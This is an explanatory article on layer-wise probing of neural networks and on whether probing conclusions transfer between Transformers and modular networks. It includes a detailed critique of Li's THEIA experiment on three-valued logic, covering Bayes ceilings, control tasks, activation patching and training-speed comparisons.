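# Layer-wise probing of Transformers and modular networks, and whether its conclusions transfer across architectures

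## Layer-wise probing and the problem of comparing architectures

Layer-wise probing is a method for finding where in a neural network a given piece of information is readable. A network turns its input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors, its activations. At each depth, a researcher trains a separate small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of the input from the activations there. The curve of accuracy against depth is the network's depth profile. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image classifiers and likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points in one machine.

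Most of what researchers know about the internals of language models comes from a single architecture, the Transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists which methods and findings hold beyond it as an open problem. Other networks consist of separate modules, send each word to a few of many subnetworks, carry a recurrent state from word to word, or run one block repeatedly. Researchers can probe all of them in the same way, but comparing the resulting curves is harder.

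### How to make a probe

Suppose the property of interest is the tense of a sentence's main verb. The researcher freezes the trained network, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights, and picks a probing site, the exact tensor from which the probe will read. Next comes a run over many labelled sentences, with the activations at that site stored. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), so a sentence yields many vectors and the probe needs one. The researcher may keep the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or take the largest value in each dimension. On these pooled vectors *h* the researcher trains a linear classifier,

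softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where the softmax turns raw scores into probabilities and only the matrix *W* and the offset *b* learn anything. The score that counts is accuracy on held-out sentences. The whole procedure then starts again, with a fresh *W* and *b*, at the next site.

Each step involves choices that affect the curve. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained their probes on 100,000 sentences per task and tested them on 10,000. For the tense task, they kept verb forms from the training set out of the test set, so that a probe could not succeed by remembering particular verbs. They also studied the effect of pooling by running the same kind of recurrent network once with its last state and once with the maximum over all states. In the image network Inception v3, some sites held over 400,000 numbers, so Alain and Bengio kept a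 random 1,000 at each site. They conceded that this favoured sites that had only 4,000 to begin with, and found no simple fair solution even within this one network.

Their results on another image classifier, ResNet-50, show what a depth profile looks like. The probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with one tiny reversal on the way. The error fell because a linear classifier can use a larger share of the information in the deeper layers, even though those layers hold no more information about the image than the early ones do. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a chain of processing steps can lose information about its input but never add any.

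The choice of probe also matters. A nonlinear probe, usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one or more hidden layers, can pick up information that a linear one misses, but it can also compute things the network itself never did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a language model's contextual vectors retain everything the sentence contained, so a probe of unlimited power would score the same at every layer. They propose giving the probe the same architecture as the component that reads those vectors, so that it measures what that component could extract. This is attractive within one architecture but awkward across two, because the components differ and so would the probes. Most comparisons use a linear probe everywhere, perhaps with a nonlinear one as a check.

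### Transformer blocks and modules

A Transformer keeps one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks of identical form. Each block has two sublayers. Attention lets each token's vector take in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. The feedforward network, itself a small MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, which Barez and colleagues write as

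*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

In a Transformer, the residual stream is the running sum that every block reads from and adds to. After any block, it equals the original token embedding plus all sublayer outputs so far. Neighbouring probing sites therefore share much of their content by construction, and information written early can remain in the stream long after its last use.

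These equations leave out LayerNorm, which subtracts each activation vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. In a pre-norm Transformer, LayerNorm acts on the input of each sublayer, *h*′ = *h* + Attn(LN(*h*)), and the stream stays unnormalised. In a post-norm Transformer, it acts after each addition, *h*′ = LN(*h* + Attn(*h*)), so the stream is normalised twice per block. The output of layer 3 is therefore a raw sum in a pre-norm model and a rescaled vector in a post-norm model, and the activation scale, the typical size of the numbers, can differ for that reason alone.

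A modular network departs further from this pattern. Its designer divides it into parts with their own parameters and restricts which inputs and which other parts' outputs each part receives. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) wired four engines this way for a logic task and probed them alongside an eight-layer Transformer. A toy network with similar wiring shows the difficulty of comparing architectures.

A modular network receives four independent random bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and must output *c* if *a* equals *b*, and *d* otherwise. Module 1 receives *a* and *b*. Modules 2 and 3 run in parallel, and both receive module 1's output. Module 2 also receives *c*, and module 3 also receives *d*. Module 4 combines their outputs. Each site has a Bayes ceiling, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the inputs available there. At module 3 the ceiling is 75%. Half the time *a* and *b* differ,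 and the answer is *d*. The other half of the time the answer is *c*, which module 3 does not receive, so a guess is right only half the time.

| Probing site | Bits that can reach it | Ceiling for the answer | Ceiling for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | *a*, *b* | 50% | 50% |
| Module 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 75% | 100% |
| Module 3 | *a*, *b*, *d* | 75% | 50% |
| Module 4 | all four | 100% | 100% |
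| Any layer of a four-layer Transformer | all four | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that each bit is a token and that attention is unrestricted, so every position has access to all four bits from the first block onward.

Suppose that probes for the answer score 75% at both module 3 and layer 3, then 100% one step later. Module 3 could not have scored higher under any training, but layer 3 could have, so its score reflects what this Transformer learned to do by that depth. The wiring all but guarantees the jump to 100% in a modular network that solves the task, whereas in the Transformer the jump is a product of training. The data processing inequality does not help here because it holds for a chain, and the modular network is not one. New information enters along the way, and probe accuracy can rise simply because that information has arrived.

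Module 3 also does not come after module 2, so a plot of the four modules in numerical order looks like a depth profile even though the order is partly arbitrary. One could match sites across architectures by the fraction of the computation completed, the inputs available, or the job each part does, but each rule pairs the sites differently. Layer numbers can mislead even in an unbranched stack. Alain and Bengio successfully trained a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, and found with probes that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

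Architectural boundaries may not settle which sites in two networks correspond. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these boundaries are not natural places to divide a network, and they cite work suggesting that some representations in language models span several layers. If so, a layer is a convenient place to measure but may not be a unit of the computation. Module boundaries are better places to divide a network, since the designer restricted what crosses them, but what happens inside a module is as open a question as what happens inside a layer.

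### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a classifier of its kind can predict a property from a network's activations, but not that the network uses that property. Belinkov (2021) treats this as the method's main limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, and describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help the models during training. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

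The syntax experiments of Pimentel and colleagues have the same gap. They built a probe shaped like an attention head and estimated that it could recover 28.0 of the roughly 31.2 bits of information about an English sentence's syntactic tree from the language model BERT. But when they examined the weights that BERT's own attention heads compute, none strongly resembled a syntax tree. The heads could use the syntax, but the experiment left open whether they do, perhaps with the syntax spread over several heads.

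Testing whether a network uses a property requires intervening on its activations. One method is to erase the property. If *w* is the direction along which a linear probe reads it, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w* removes the component along that direction, and the network continues from the altered vector. Another method is activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Erasure has given mixed results. According to Belinkov, Elazar and colleagues found that removing a highly readable property need not hurt a language model's predictions much. This does not settle whether the model used the property because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another path.

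A low score also doesn't establish that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form this probe cannot decode. Only a ceiling calculation like the one for the toy network can rule that out, and such calculations are rarely available for language.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even the claim that a property is readable from the activations needs a comparison, because a probe can learn a task by itself. To test for this, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept it fixed across all sentences, and trained the probe to predict these tags. Accuracy on this control task shows how well the probe can memorise from the activations. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

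Hewitt and Liang's results on the first layer of the recurrent language model ELMo show why accuracy alone is not a reliable measure. A linear probe and an MLP probe were almost equally accurate on real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but the MLP probe was much more accurate on random ones (92.8% against 71.2%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it.

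If two layers of the same width in one model can differ that much in how easily a probe memorises from them, we can infer little about one architecture from a control score measured on another. Differences in width add to the problem. Li's modular network uses 128-dimensional vectors and the Transformer compared with it uses 192-dimensional ones, so a linear probe on the Transformer has 50% more weights with which to memorise.

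The second comparison is with an untrained network of the same architecture. Random weights scramble the input but seldom destroy the information in it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained recurrent network came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 on a harder grammatical tagging task. When the probe had only 1% of its training data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse even than giving each word its most frequent tag. They explained that the untrained network's states were better than any trained model's for identifying neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough data could memorise which words go with which tags.

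Pimentel and colleagues got a different result with an untrained Transformer. Their attention-shaped probe could not extract most of the syntactic tree from it. The tasks and probes differ too much to attribute the difference to architecture alone. Still, there is good reason to expect the untrained baseline to vary with how a network is connected. A random recurrent network blends each word with its predecessors, a random Transformer carries each token's embedding forward in the residual stream, and a random module passes on only what enters it. In the toy network, a probe on an untrained module 3 would recover something about *d* and nothing about *c*. Subtracting one architecture's baseline from another's score would therefore attribute effects of the connections to training.

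Controls have weaknesses too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that gets the label by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The problem is the assumption that the control score is due to the probe alone, since activations may happen to make a random labelling easy to learn.

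The control also has to fit the likely shortcut. Assigning each word a random tag suits probes for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend this control to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes outscored this control in all 50 cases at the layers under study, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average margin was about 0.28 in the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In a modular network,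 the obvious shortcut is to detect which inputs enter at the site.

### Four meanings of "the conclusion transfers"

The claim that a probing conclusion transfers to a new architecture can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest kind of transfer is that the method works on a new network, meaning that fresh probes trained on that network beat its own controls. Conneau and colleagues observed that probing needs only a vector from a sentence encoder, and they ran the same ten tasks on recurrent and convolutional encoders. This kind of transfer is common, but it can fail, for example where part of a network stays idle on some inputs and so produces no vector to probe.

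A stronger claim is that the depth profile has the same shape in both networks, with the property becoming readable early, late, or all at once in each. This claim requires a rule for matching sites, and the toy network shows how much the conclusion depends on that rule. It also requires networks that differ in little besides architecture. Pimentel and colleagues found that syntax was most extractable at layer 7 in BERT and ALBERT but at layer 9 in RoBERTa, although all three are closely related Transformers. Belinkov warns that results from models with different training data support conclusions about those trained models, not about their architectures. The remedy is a matched baseline, a comparison network made equal in data, size, training recipe or final accuracy, but a researcher can seldom match all of these at once.

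The third claim, that the same variables affect the output in both networks, is causal, and only interventions in each network can support it. Two networks can have matching probing profiles even if one uses the property and the other only encodes it. They can also depend on the same variable but make it decodable at quite different depths.

Finally, a researcher may claim that a trained probe works on another architecture with *W* and *b* unchanged. A probe trained on vectors of 128 numbers cannot be applied to vectors of 192, because the multiplication by *W* is undefined. Even when the widths match, the two networks may represent the same information in different bases. If every vector at some site is rotated by a matrix *R*, and the weights that read from that site undo the rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before. A retrained linear probe can then do as well as the old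 one, but the old one may fail completely. Nothing in training ensures that two networks end up with the same rotation. Barez and colleagues note that probes degrade even between two checkpoints of a single training run, because the activations may come to occupy different bases. If a probe did work unchanged on another architecture, that would be evidence that both networks encode the property along the same direction, which the other three claims leave open.

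## The THEIA experiment on a modular network and a Transformer

Li probed the modular logic network, THEIA, at the output of each of its four modules and the Transformer at each of its eight layers. In THEIA, a probe cannot read the answer well until the last module. In the Transformer, a probe reads it almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Li concludes that the two networks reach the same answers by different internal routes, and that THEIA delays its commitment to an answer. But THEIA's wiring keeps some of the inputs out of its early modules, and an estimate based on the numbers in Li's appendices shows that this alone accounts for nearly all of the delay.

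### Three-valued logic and the task

Kleene's strong three-valued logic adds a third value, Unknown (U), to True (T) and False (F). An expression with an unknown part gets a definite value only if that value would be the same however the unknown part turned out. Two entries from the truth table for AND show the rule:

F ∧ U = F, but T ∧ U = U.

A conjunction with one false part is false whatever the other part is, so False absorbs Unknown. If one part is true and the other is Unknown, the result depends on the Unknown part and is therefore Unknown. For OR, the absorbing value is True: T ∨ U = T, while F ∨ U = U. SQL, the standard database language, handles missing entries the same way.

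Each example in Li's data has three steps. First, an arithmetic operation on two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, gives a result *c*. The second step separately determines whether *c* stands in a relation *R* (such as ≥) to a third number *d* (the order value) and whether *c* belongs to a set *S* (the set value). Finally, a logical operator combines these two values into the verdict, which the network must output. For example, take 7 + 5 = 12, with *d* = 9, the relation "greater than", and a set that lacks 12. The order value is True and the set value is False, so the verdict is True if the operator is OR and False if it is AND.

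Li marks each of *a*, *b*, *d* and *S* as Unknown independently with probability 0.15. If *a* or *b* is Unknown, so are *c*, the order value and the set value, and the verdict is then Unknown under every operator Li names. An Unknown *d* affects only the order value, so the verdict can still be definite. To build test cases where only the order value was Unknown, Li first hid *a*, but this made the set value Unknown too, so the test measured the wrong entry of the truth table. Li fixed this by hiding *d* instead.

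Both networks learned the task. Their accuracy exceeds 99% even on the truth-table entries that involve Unknown, except in one of the Transformer's eight training runs.

### Four engines and the inputs they receive

THEIA's modules, which Li calls engines, are small stacks of MLP layers. With vectors in bold, the whole network is:

**c** = Arithmetic(*a*, *b*, ⊕)

**v**₁ = Order(*B*₁(**c**) + **c**, *d*, *R*)

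**v**₂ = Set(*B*₂(**c**) + **c**, *S*)

output = Head(Logic(**v**₁, **v**₂, ⊙))

Here ⊕ is the arithmetic operation and ⊙ the logical operator. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are "bridges", small layers that adapt the arithmetic vector for the engine that receives it. The head compares the Logic Engine's output with three reference vectors, one for each verdict, and outputs the verdict whose vector is closest.

The Order and Set Engines work in parallel, and neither receives the other's output. The logical operator enters only at the Logic Engine. This layout is nearly the same as that of the four-bit toy network described earlier.

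The Transformer has access to every input from the first block onward, like the one in the toy example. It is also somewhat larger than THEIA, and Li trained it with different settings, so the two differ in more than their wiring.

### The two verdict profiles

Li's probe was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. It had to predict which of the three verdicts was correct. Li trained each network five times from different random seeds, and collected activations on 50,000 examples from each trained copy. The average accuracies were:

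| Network | Probing site | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| THEIA | Arithmetic | 60.9% |
| THEIA | Order | 67.2% |
| THEIA | Set | 69.7% |
| THEIA | Logic | 99.9% |
| Transformer | Input embedding | 75.0% |
| Transformer | Layer 1 | 78.1% |
| Transformer | Layer 2 | 78.5% |
| Transformer | Layer 3 | 85.9% |
| Transformer | Layer 4 | 99.9% |
| Transformer | Layers 5 to 8 | 100.0% |

The five copies of each network give similar results, except at the Transformer's third layer, where the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. Some copies had evidently completed more of the computation by that layer than others.

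Li called THEIA's pattern the "delayed verdict" in an earlier version of the paper. In later versions, Li calls it "uncertainty-verdict asymmetric propagation", because the early engines carry information about missing inputs but little about the verdict. Li still describes the Transformer as following "a qualitatively different representational trajectory" in the abstract for a 2026 workshop.

Li does not state, in the main text or the appendices, whether or how the Transformer's token vectors were pooled for the probe, and this affects the Transformer's half of the table. Researchers also train probes on each token separately, according to *attention probes*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI. Unless Li packed several inputs into one token, the 75.0% accuracy at the input embedding means that the probe must have read some combination of tokens, such as their average. Before the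 first block, no information has moved between tokens, so each token's vector reflects only its own input. Knowing only whether *a* is missing, for example, supports an accuracy of about 48%, and no other single input does much better. An average can hide a verdict that is already clear at one position, so a different way of reading the tokens might have moved the jump to an earlier layer.

### How well could any probe detect a missing input?

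Li also trained probes to predict whether an example has any missing input. Li calls this signal Has-Unknown and gives a formula for its Bayes ceiling at each boundary in THEIA.

Each of the four inputs that can be missing carries a flag that records whether it is. Suppose *k* of the four flags have entered by some boundary. If any of them marks a missing input, the answer is certainly yes. If none does, the best guess is no, because even two unseen flags together have only a 28% chance of containing a missing input. The guess is correct whenever all four inputs are present, which happens with probability 0.85⁴, or about 0.522. The ceiling is therefore

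(1 − 0.85ᵏ) + 0.85⁴.

With two flags this comes to 0.7995, with three to 0.9079, and with all four to 1. Always guessing "no" would score 52.2%.

| Boundary | Flags that have entered | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | *a*, *b* | 79.95% | 80.03% |
| Order | *a*, *b*, *d* | 90.79% | 91.09% |
| Set | *a*, *b*, *S* | 90.79% | 90.77% |
| Logic | all four | 100% | 99.76% |

In the current version of the paper, the measured values come from a wide nonlinear probe. They match the ceilings closely, although the score at the Order boundary is slightly above its ceiling. Li offers three possible explanations for the excess: chance in selecting the probe, a leak of information about *S*'s flag into the Order Engine during training, or an interaction between the flags and the arithmetic. Only chance is possible. The Order Engine's output is a function of inputs that are statistically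 independent of *S*'s flag, so no choice of weights could make it informative about that flag. The ceiling also already allows for every use of the inputs that have entered. Chance is enough to explain the excess because an accuracy near 91% on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Averaging over the five copies of the network does not reduce that error, since Li used the same examples for all of them.

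### A ceiling for the verdict at each boundary

For the verdict, Li uses a single reference of 73.4% at all three early boundaries. This is the score of a hypothetical predictor that always detects whether the verdict is Unknown and, when it is not, predicts the more common of True and False. About 40.3% of verdicts are Unknown, so the more common definite verdict must make up about 33.1% of all examples. THEIA's early engines all score below this reference, which Li takes to mean that they carry information about uncertainty but little about whether the verdict is True or False.

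The early engines don't receive enough input to always determine whether the verdict is Unknown. At the Arithmetic boundary, only *a*, *b* and the arithmetic operation have entered the network. If *a* or *b* is missing, which happens in 27.75% of examples, the verdict is certainly Unknown. Otherwise the best guess is the more common definite verdict, which is right in another 33.1% of examples. The total is 60.9%, exactly what Li measured. No training could have made a network with this wiring do noticeably better, even though its score is more than 12 points below the reference.

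The same calculation is possible for the Order and Set boundaries, but it depends on the mix of operators, which Li does not fully describe. Li names four operators (AND, OR, implication and equivalence), but the data contain five. The fifth may be negation of the order value. This is a guess, because Li states that the network has no built-in negation, but it reproduces several published figures. For example, with negation as the fifth operator, 40.4% of verdicts would be Unknown, compared with 40.3% in Li's data.

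The table below gives approximate ceilings both ways, assuming that all operators are equally common, that definite order and set values are independent of each other, and that each is True half the time.

| Probing site | Inputs that have entered | Ceiling, four named operators | Ceiling, with negation as the fifth | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | *a*, *b*, ⊕ | 61.7% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
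| Order | *a*, *b*, ⊕, *d*, *R* | 66.8% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Set | *a*, *b*, ⊕, *S* | 74.5% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Logic | all | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Any Transformer site | all | 100% | 100% | 75.0% to 100.0% |

The ceiling is higher at Set than at Order because the set value is more informative about the verdict. If the set value is True, both OR and implication give True whatever the order value is. A True order value fixes the verdict for at most one operator.

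THEIA's probes score within about a point of the ceiling at every boundary when negation is included. With only the four named operators, the Set score is almost 5 points below the ceiling, which could reflect a learned delay at that one boundary. In both cases, most of THEIA's profile reflects which inputs have arrived.

This also weakens Li's test of the claim. Li writes that a nonlinear probe scoring above 73.4% at any of the first three boundaries would refute the claim, but no network wired like THEIA could produce such a score at Arithmetic or Order.

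Li notes that the Transformer's input embedding already scores above the uncertainty-only reference. The embedding contains the operator, which is a strong clue to the verdict because AND mostly yields False, while OR and implication mostly yield True. A predictor that used only the operator and the four flags, ignoring the numbers and the set, would score about 75.3% with negation as the fifth operator, or 76.8% with the four named ones. The probe scored 75.0%, which doesn't require the Transformer to have done any reasoning yet.

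### Nonlinear probes and operator controls

Linear probes score low in THEIA's early engines, but the verdict could be there in a form they miss. In the earlier version of the paper, Li tested this with an MLP probe with two hidden layers. It scored 61.1%, 67.6%, 70.4% and 100.0% at the four boundaries, at most 0.7 points above the linear probe. Li had picked the training epoch with the best test score, which favours the probe. In the current version, Li chooses the epoch on separate data and tries probes with two, four and six hidden layers. The best average at any early boundary was 69.9%, at Set, and doubling the probe's width raised this only to 70.2%.

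These results are solid and show that the linear probe missed little. But they can't distinguish a network that has the inputs for its verdict and has not yet computed it from one that lacks those inputs, because no probe can exceed the accuracy that the available inputs allow. In the Transformer, a large enough probe could learn the whole task from the token embeddings and score close to 100% at every depth. Li's nonlinear results cover only THEIA. If someone ran the same probes on the Transformer, a flat accuracy curve in one network and a rising one in the other would partly reflect the information available to the probes.

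Li also probed the early engines for the logical operator. Accuracy was 19.9% at Arithmetic, 19.8% at Order and 20.2% at Set, where chance is 20%. The wiring guarantees chance-level accuracy here, and Li describes the test as a sanity check.

Another set of controls concerns the Set boundary. Among examples with a definite verdict, always guessing the commoner one would be right 56.0% of the time, but the probe at Set reached 60.1%. So the Set Engine's output does contain some information about True versus False. Li traces it to the set value, which is correlated with the verdict, and this is surely correct. To rule out anything further, Li repeated the probe separately for each named operator:

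| Operator | Probe at Set | Always guessing the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| OR | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Implication | 71.1% | 78.4% |
| Equivalence | 51.3% | 50.2% |

Li reads the shortfall for the first three operators as evidence against any leak of the verdict, but it is better evidence of a problem with the probe. A classifier can always match the majority baseline by ignoring the activations, so one that scores 6 or 7 points below it has not made good use of whatever information they contain. A control probe given only the operator has the same problem. It scored 48.4%, although the right-hand column implies that the operator alone should allow roughly 70%. Li's conclusion about leakage is still right, but for the simpler reason that the operator and the order value never reach the Set Engine.

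### Activation patching

Probes show only that information is readable, so Li also intervened on the network. The experiment used pairs of examples with the operator OR and a false set value. The examples in each pair had the same *a*, *b*, arithmetic operation and set. In the first, Li chose *d* so that the order value was True, which made the verdict T ∨ F = T. In the second, *d* was missing, so the verdict was U ∨ F = U. Li then ran THEIA on the first example, replaced the Order Engine's output, **v**₁, with the corresponding vector from the second, and checked whether the answer changed from True to Unknown.

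For one trained copy, Li built 1,000 pairs and kept the 986 for which the network had answered both members correctly. The verdict flipped in all 986, and in all 4,898 pairs kept across the five copies. In a version with AND, where the verdict should change from T ∧ T = T to U ∧ T = U, it flipped in all 4,719.

This result was all but guaranteed, though Li takes it to rule out a shortcut by which information about the order value might bypass **v**₁ on its way to the output. The Logic Engine has three inputs. Two of them, **v**₂ and the operator, are the same in both members of a pair, and Li verified that **v**₂ matched byte for byte. The patch replaces the third, **v**₁, so the network then repeats its computation for the second example, and Li had kept only pairs where that computation gives Unknown. The perfect score confirms that the code follows the wiring diagram, with no forgotten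 connection from *d* to the Logic Engine, but it provides no new information about how the Logic Engine uses **v**₁.

A more demanding test would take **v**₁ from an unrelated example, with different numbers and a different set. The probes show that the Order Engine's output still contains a good deal of information about the number *c*, so the transplanted vector and **v**₂ would carry conflicting information about *c*. If the verdict still followed the transplanted order value, the Logic Engine would have to be using the truth value and ignoring the number. A high flip rate would be informative because the rate could fall well below 100% in this experiment.

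Li patched only THEIA, so there is no evidence about which layer's verdict information the Transformer's output depends on. Li's description of the Transformer as committing to a verdict in its middle layers can therefore only mean that a linear probe for the verdict succeeds from layer 4 on.

### Does THEIA defer its verdict?

Li anticipates part of the objection from wiring. In the current version of the paper, Li concedes that the network's structure partly determines how readable the verdict can be in the early engines. But Li argues that "the asymmetry is not forced by data flow alone", because Has-Unknown and the verdict pass through the same engines and bridges, yet only one is readable early.

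Strictly speaking, this is true, because the wiring only sets upper limits. A badly trained THEIA could fail to record missing inputs at all. But a THEIA that solves the task has to record in the vector **c** whether *a* or *b* is missing, because **c** is the only route by which they affect anything later, and the verdict is always Unknown when either is missing. That information allows 79.95% on Has-Unknown. The constraint is a little looser at the next two boundaries, since the information could reach the Logic Engine through either the Order or the Set Engine. Detecting a missing input requires only what has already arrived, while the verdict also depends on an operator that none of the engines before the Logic Engine receives.

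Li agrees that the two profiles can't be compared row by row, since engines and Transformer layers don't correspond, and instead compares their overall trajectories, calling THEIA's "monotone delayed commitment". But the trajectory depends on the wiring as much as the individual scores do. THEIA's accuracy rises as the ceiling rises, and it rises at every step only if Order is listed before Set, although the two run in parallel. In the opposite order, the accuracies would be 60.9%, 69.7%, 67.2% and 99.9%.

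If deferral means that a network has what it needs for a verdict but doesn't yet express one, the Transformer fits the description better than THEIA does. All the inputs are available at layers 1 and 2, yet the probe still falls more than 20 points short of the ceiling. The reason may simply be that the Transformer needs about four layers to compute the verdict, since it has to do the arithmetic before the comparison and the comparison before the logic.

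Training did shape THEIA in ways that the wiring left open. Li's other probes read the order value with 100.0% accuracy at the Order boundary and the set value with 98.1% accuracy at the Set boundary. Each engine therefore learned to do its own comparison or membership test, although the wiring would have let it pass on its raw inputs in encoded form and leave that work to the Logic Engine. At the boundaries where a value's own inputs have not all entered, its accuracy stays between 58.3% and 58.8%. This is again what the flags of *a* and *b* allow, since 27.75% of the examples are certainly Unknown and guessing True for the rest gives about 58.5% in total.

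Training also determines what happens to the number *c*. A linear probe explains 84% of its variance at Arithmetic and Order, 81% at Set and only 16% at Logic. The wiring would have let the number through, but it is no longer needed for the verdict. The Logic boundary retains more information about missing inputs than the verdict requires. The verdict alone would predict Has-Unknown with 92.5% accuracy, but the probe at that boundary reaches 99.7%. Some trace of the missing input remains even when a definite value has absorbed an Unknown. A comparison with an untrained THEIA would show whether the network learned to keep that trace or just never removed it.

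Probe accuracy for the verdict should be compared with the Bayes ceiling at each site. With negation as the fifth operator, this ceiling is about 61%, 67%, 71% and 100% at THEIA's four boundaries, and 100% throughout the Transformer. By that standard, THEIA's verdict could form early or late only inside the Logic Engine, which Li probed only at its output. Probing each of the Logic Engine's internal layers would match the Transformer's profile better than probing the four boundaries does.

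Changing where the inputs enter each network would test the claim more directly. One could feed all the inputs to every engine in THEIA and retrain it, or mask the operator in the Transformer until a late layer. If probes still could not decode the verdict from THEIA's early engines even with all the inputs available, that would be evidence that a modular network defers computing it.

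## How the Transformer baseline in the THEIA experiment was matched

Differences in architecture, training, or both may explain why THEIA and the Transformer have such different verdict profiles. Li trained the two with different optimiser settings and probed only an untuned version of the Transformer.

### Equal and unequal settings

The learning rate controls how far each update moves a network's weights. The batch size is the number of examples behind each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The main comparison looked like this:

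| | THEIA | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Parameters | 2.75 million | 3.64 million |
| Vector width | 128 | 192 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Epoch limit | 200 | 150 |
| Runs that met the stopping rule | 5 of 5 | 7 of 8 |
| Final accuracy | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| Average training time | 7.93 minutes | 51.5 minutes |

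Both models had the same stopping rule. Training ended after two consecutive checks in which overall accuracy exceeded 99.9% and accuracy on each of 12 truth-table entries involving Unknown exceeded 99%.

The two networks trained with different optimiser configurations, although one passage in Li's main text says they shared one, with a learning rate of 0.001. Li corrects this in Appendix G, where an audit of the original run records showed that the Transformer had used its own development settings and that a launch script's documentation had misdescribed them. The accuracies and times stand, but they compare two sets of defaults, neither tuned for this task. Li points out that Transformers usually train better with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, so the use of THEIA's settings was not the reason the Transformer was slow.

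Using default settings can also bias a comparison. Kasimbeg (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, notes that researchers must tune settings like these for each new workload to get the best results. In Kasimbeg's tests, even the best methods designed to work without a learning rate performed slightly worse than a conventional optimiser.

### How much faster does THEIA train?

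Li's headline result is that THEIA trains 6.5 times faster than the Transformer. The ratio falls to about 3.6 when only the Transformer gets a better training recipe, and to 4.93 when both networks get it. This recipe, which is standard for Transformers, raises the learning rate gradually to a peak of 0.0001 over the first five epochs.

| Recipe | Finishing line | THEIA | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
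| Each network's default | Full stopping rule | 7.93 min | 51.5 min | 6.5 |
| Each network's default | 99.9% overall | 5.7 min | 39.5 min | 7.0 |
| Transformer recipe for the Transformer only | Full rule for THEIA, the 12 entries for the Transformer | 7.93 min | 28.8 min | 3.6 |
| Transformer recipe for the Transformer only | 99.9% overall | 5.7 min | 39.7 min | 7.0 |
| Transformer recipe for both | Probably the full rule | 9.88 min | 48.68 min | 4.93 |

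Much of the drop to 3.6 comes from a change in the stopping criterion rather than from tuning. The tuned Transformer took 28.8 minutes to get all 12 entries above 99%, but the full rule also requires 99.9% overall accuracy, which took 39.7 minutes on average. By the full rule, the ratio is therefore at least 39.7/7.93, or 5.0. Li argues that overall accuracy is a misleading milestone here because the tuned recipe stabilises the rare truth-table entries early. That may be so, but then THEIA's time should also be measured to the point where all 12 entries exceed 99%. Li gives that time for one run, seed 42, in which THEIA took 7.31 minutes and the tuned Transformer took 28.9, a ratio of 4.0.

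Li also writes that the ratios of 3.6 and 4.93 share one Transformer time, but the first uses 28.8 minutes and the second 48.68. The most likely explanation is again that the two times use different finishing lines. If 48.68 minutes is the tuned Transformer's time under the full rule, dividing it by THEIA's default time gives 6.1, and tuning the Transformer hardly changed the result. The ratio of 4.93 is lower mainly because the Transformer's recipe slowed THEIA by about 25%.

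The first ratio compares the two networks with their untuned defaults, the second improves the recipe only for the Transformer, and the third uses a recipe that suits THEIA badly. None of them compares two tuned networks, and even the Transformer was tuned only by adopting a single ready-made recipe, without a search. Li acknowledges this and leaves a symmetric comparison to future work.

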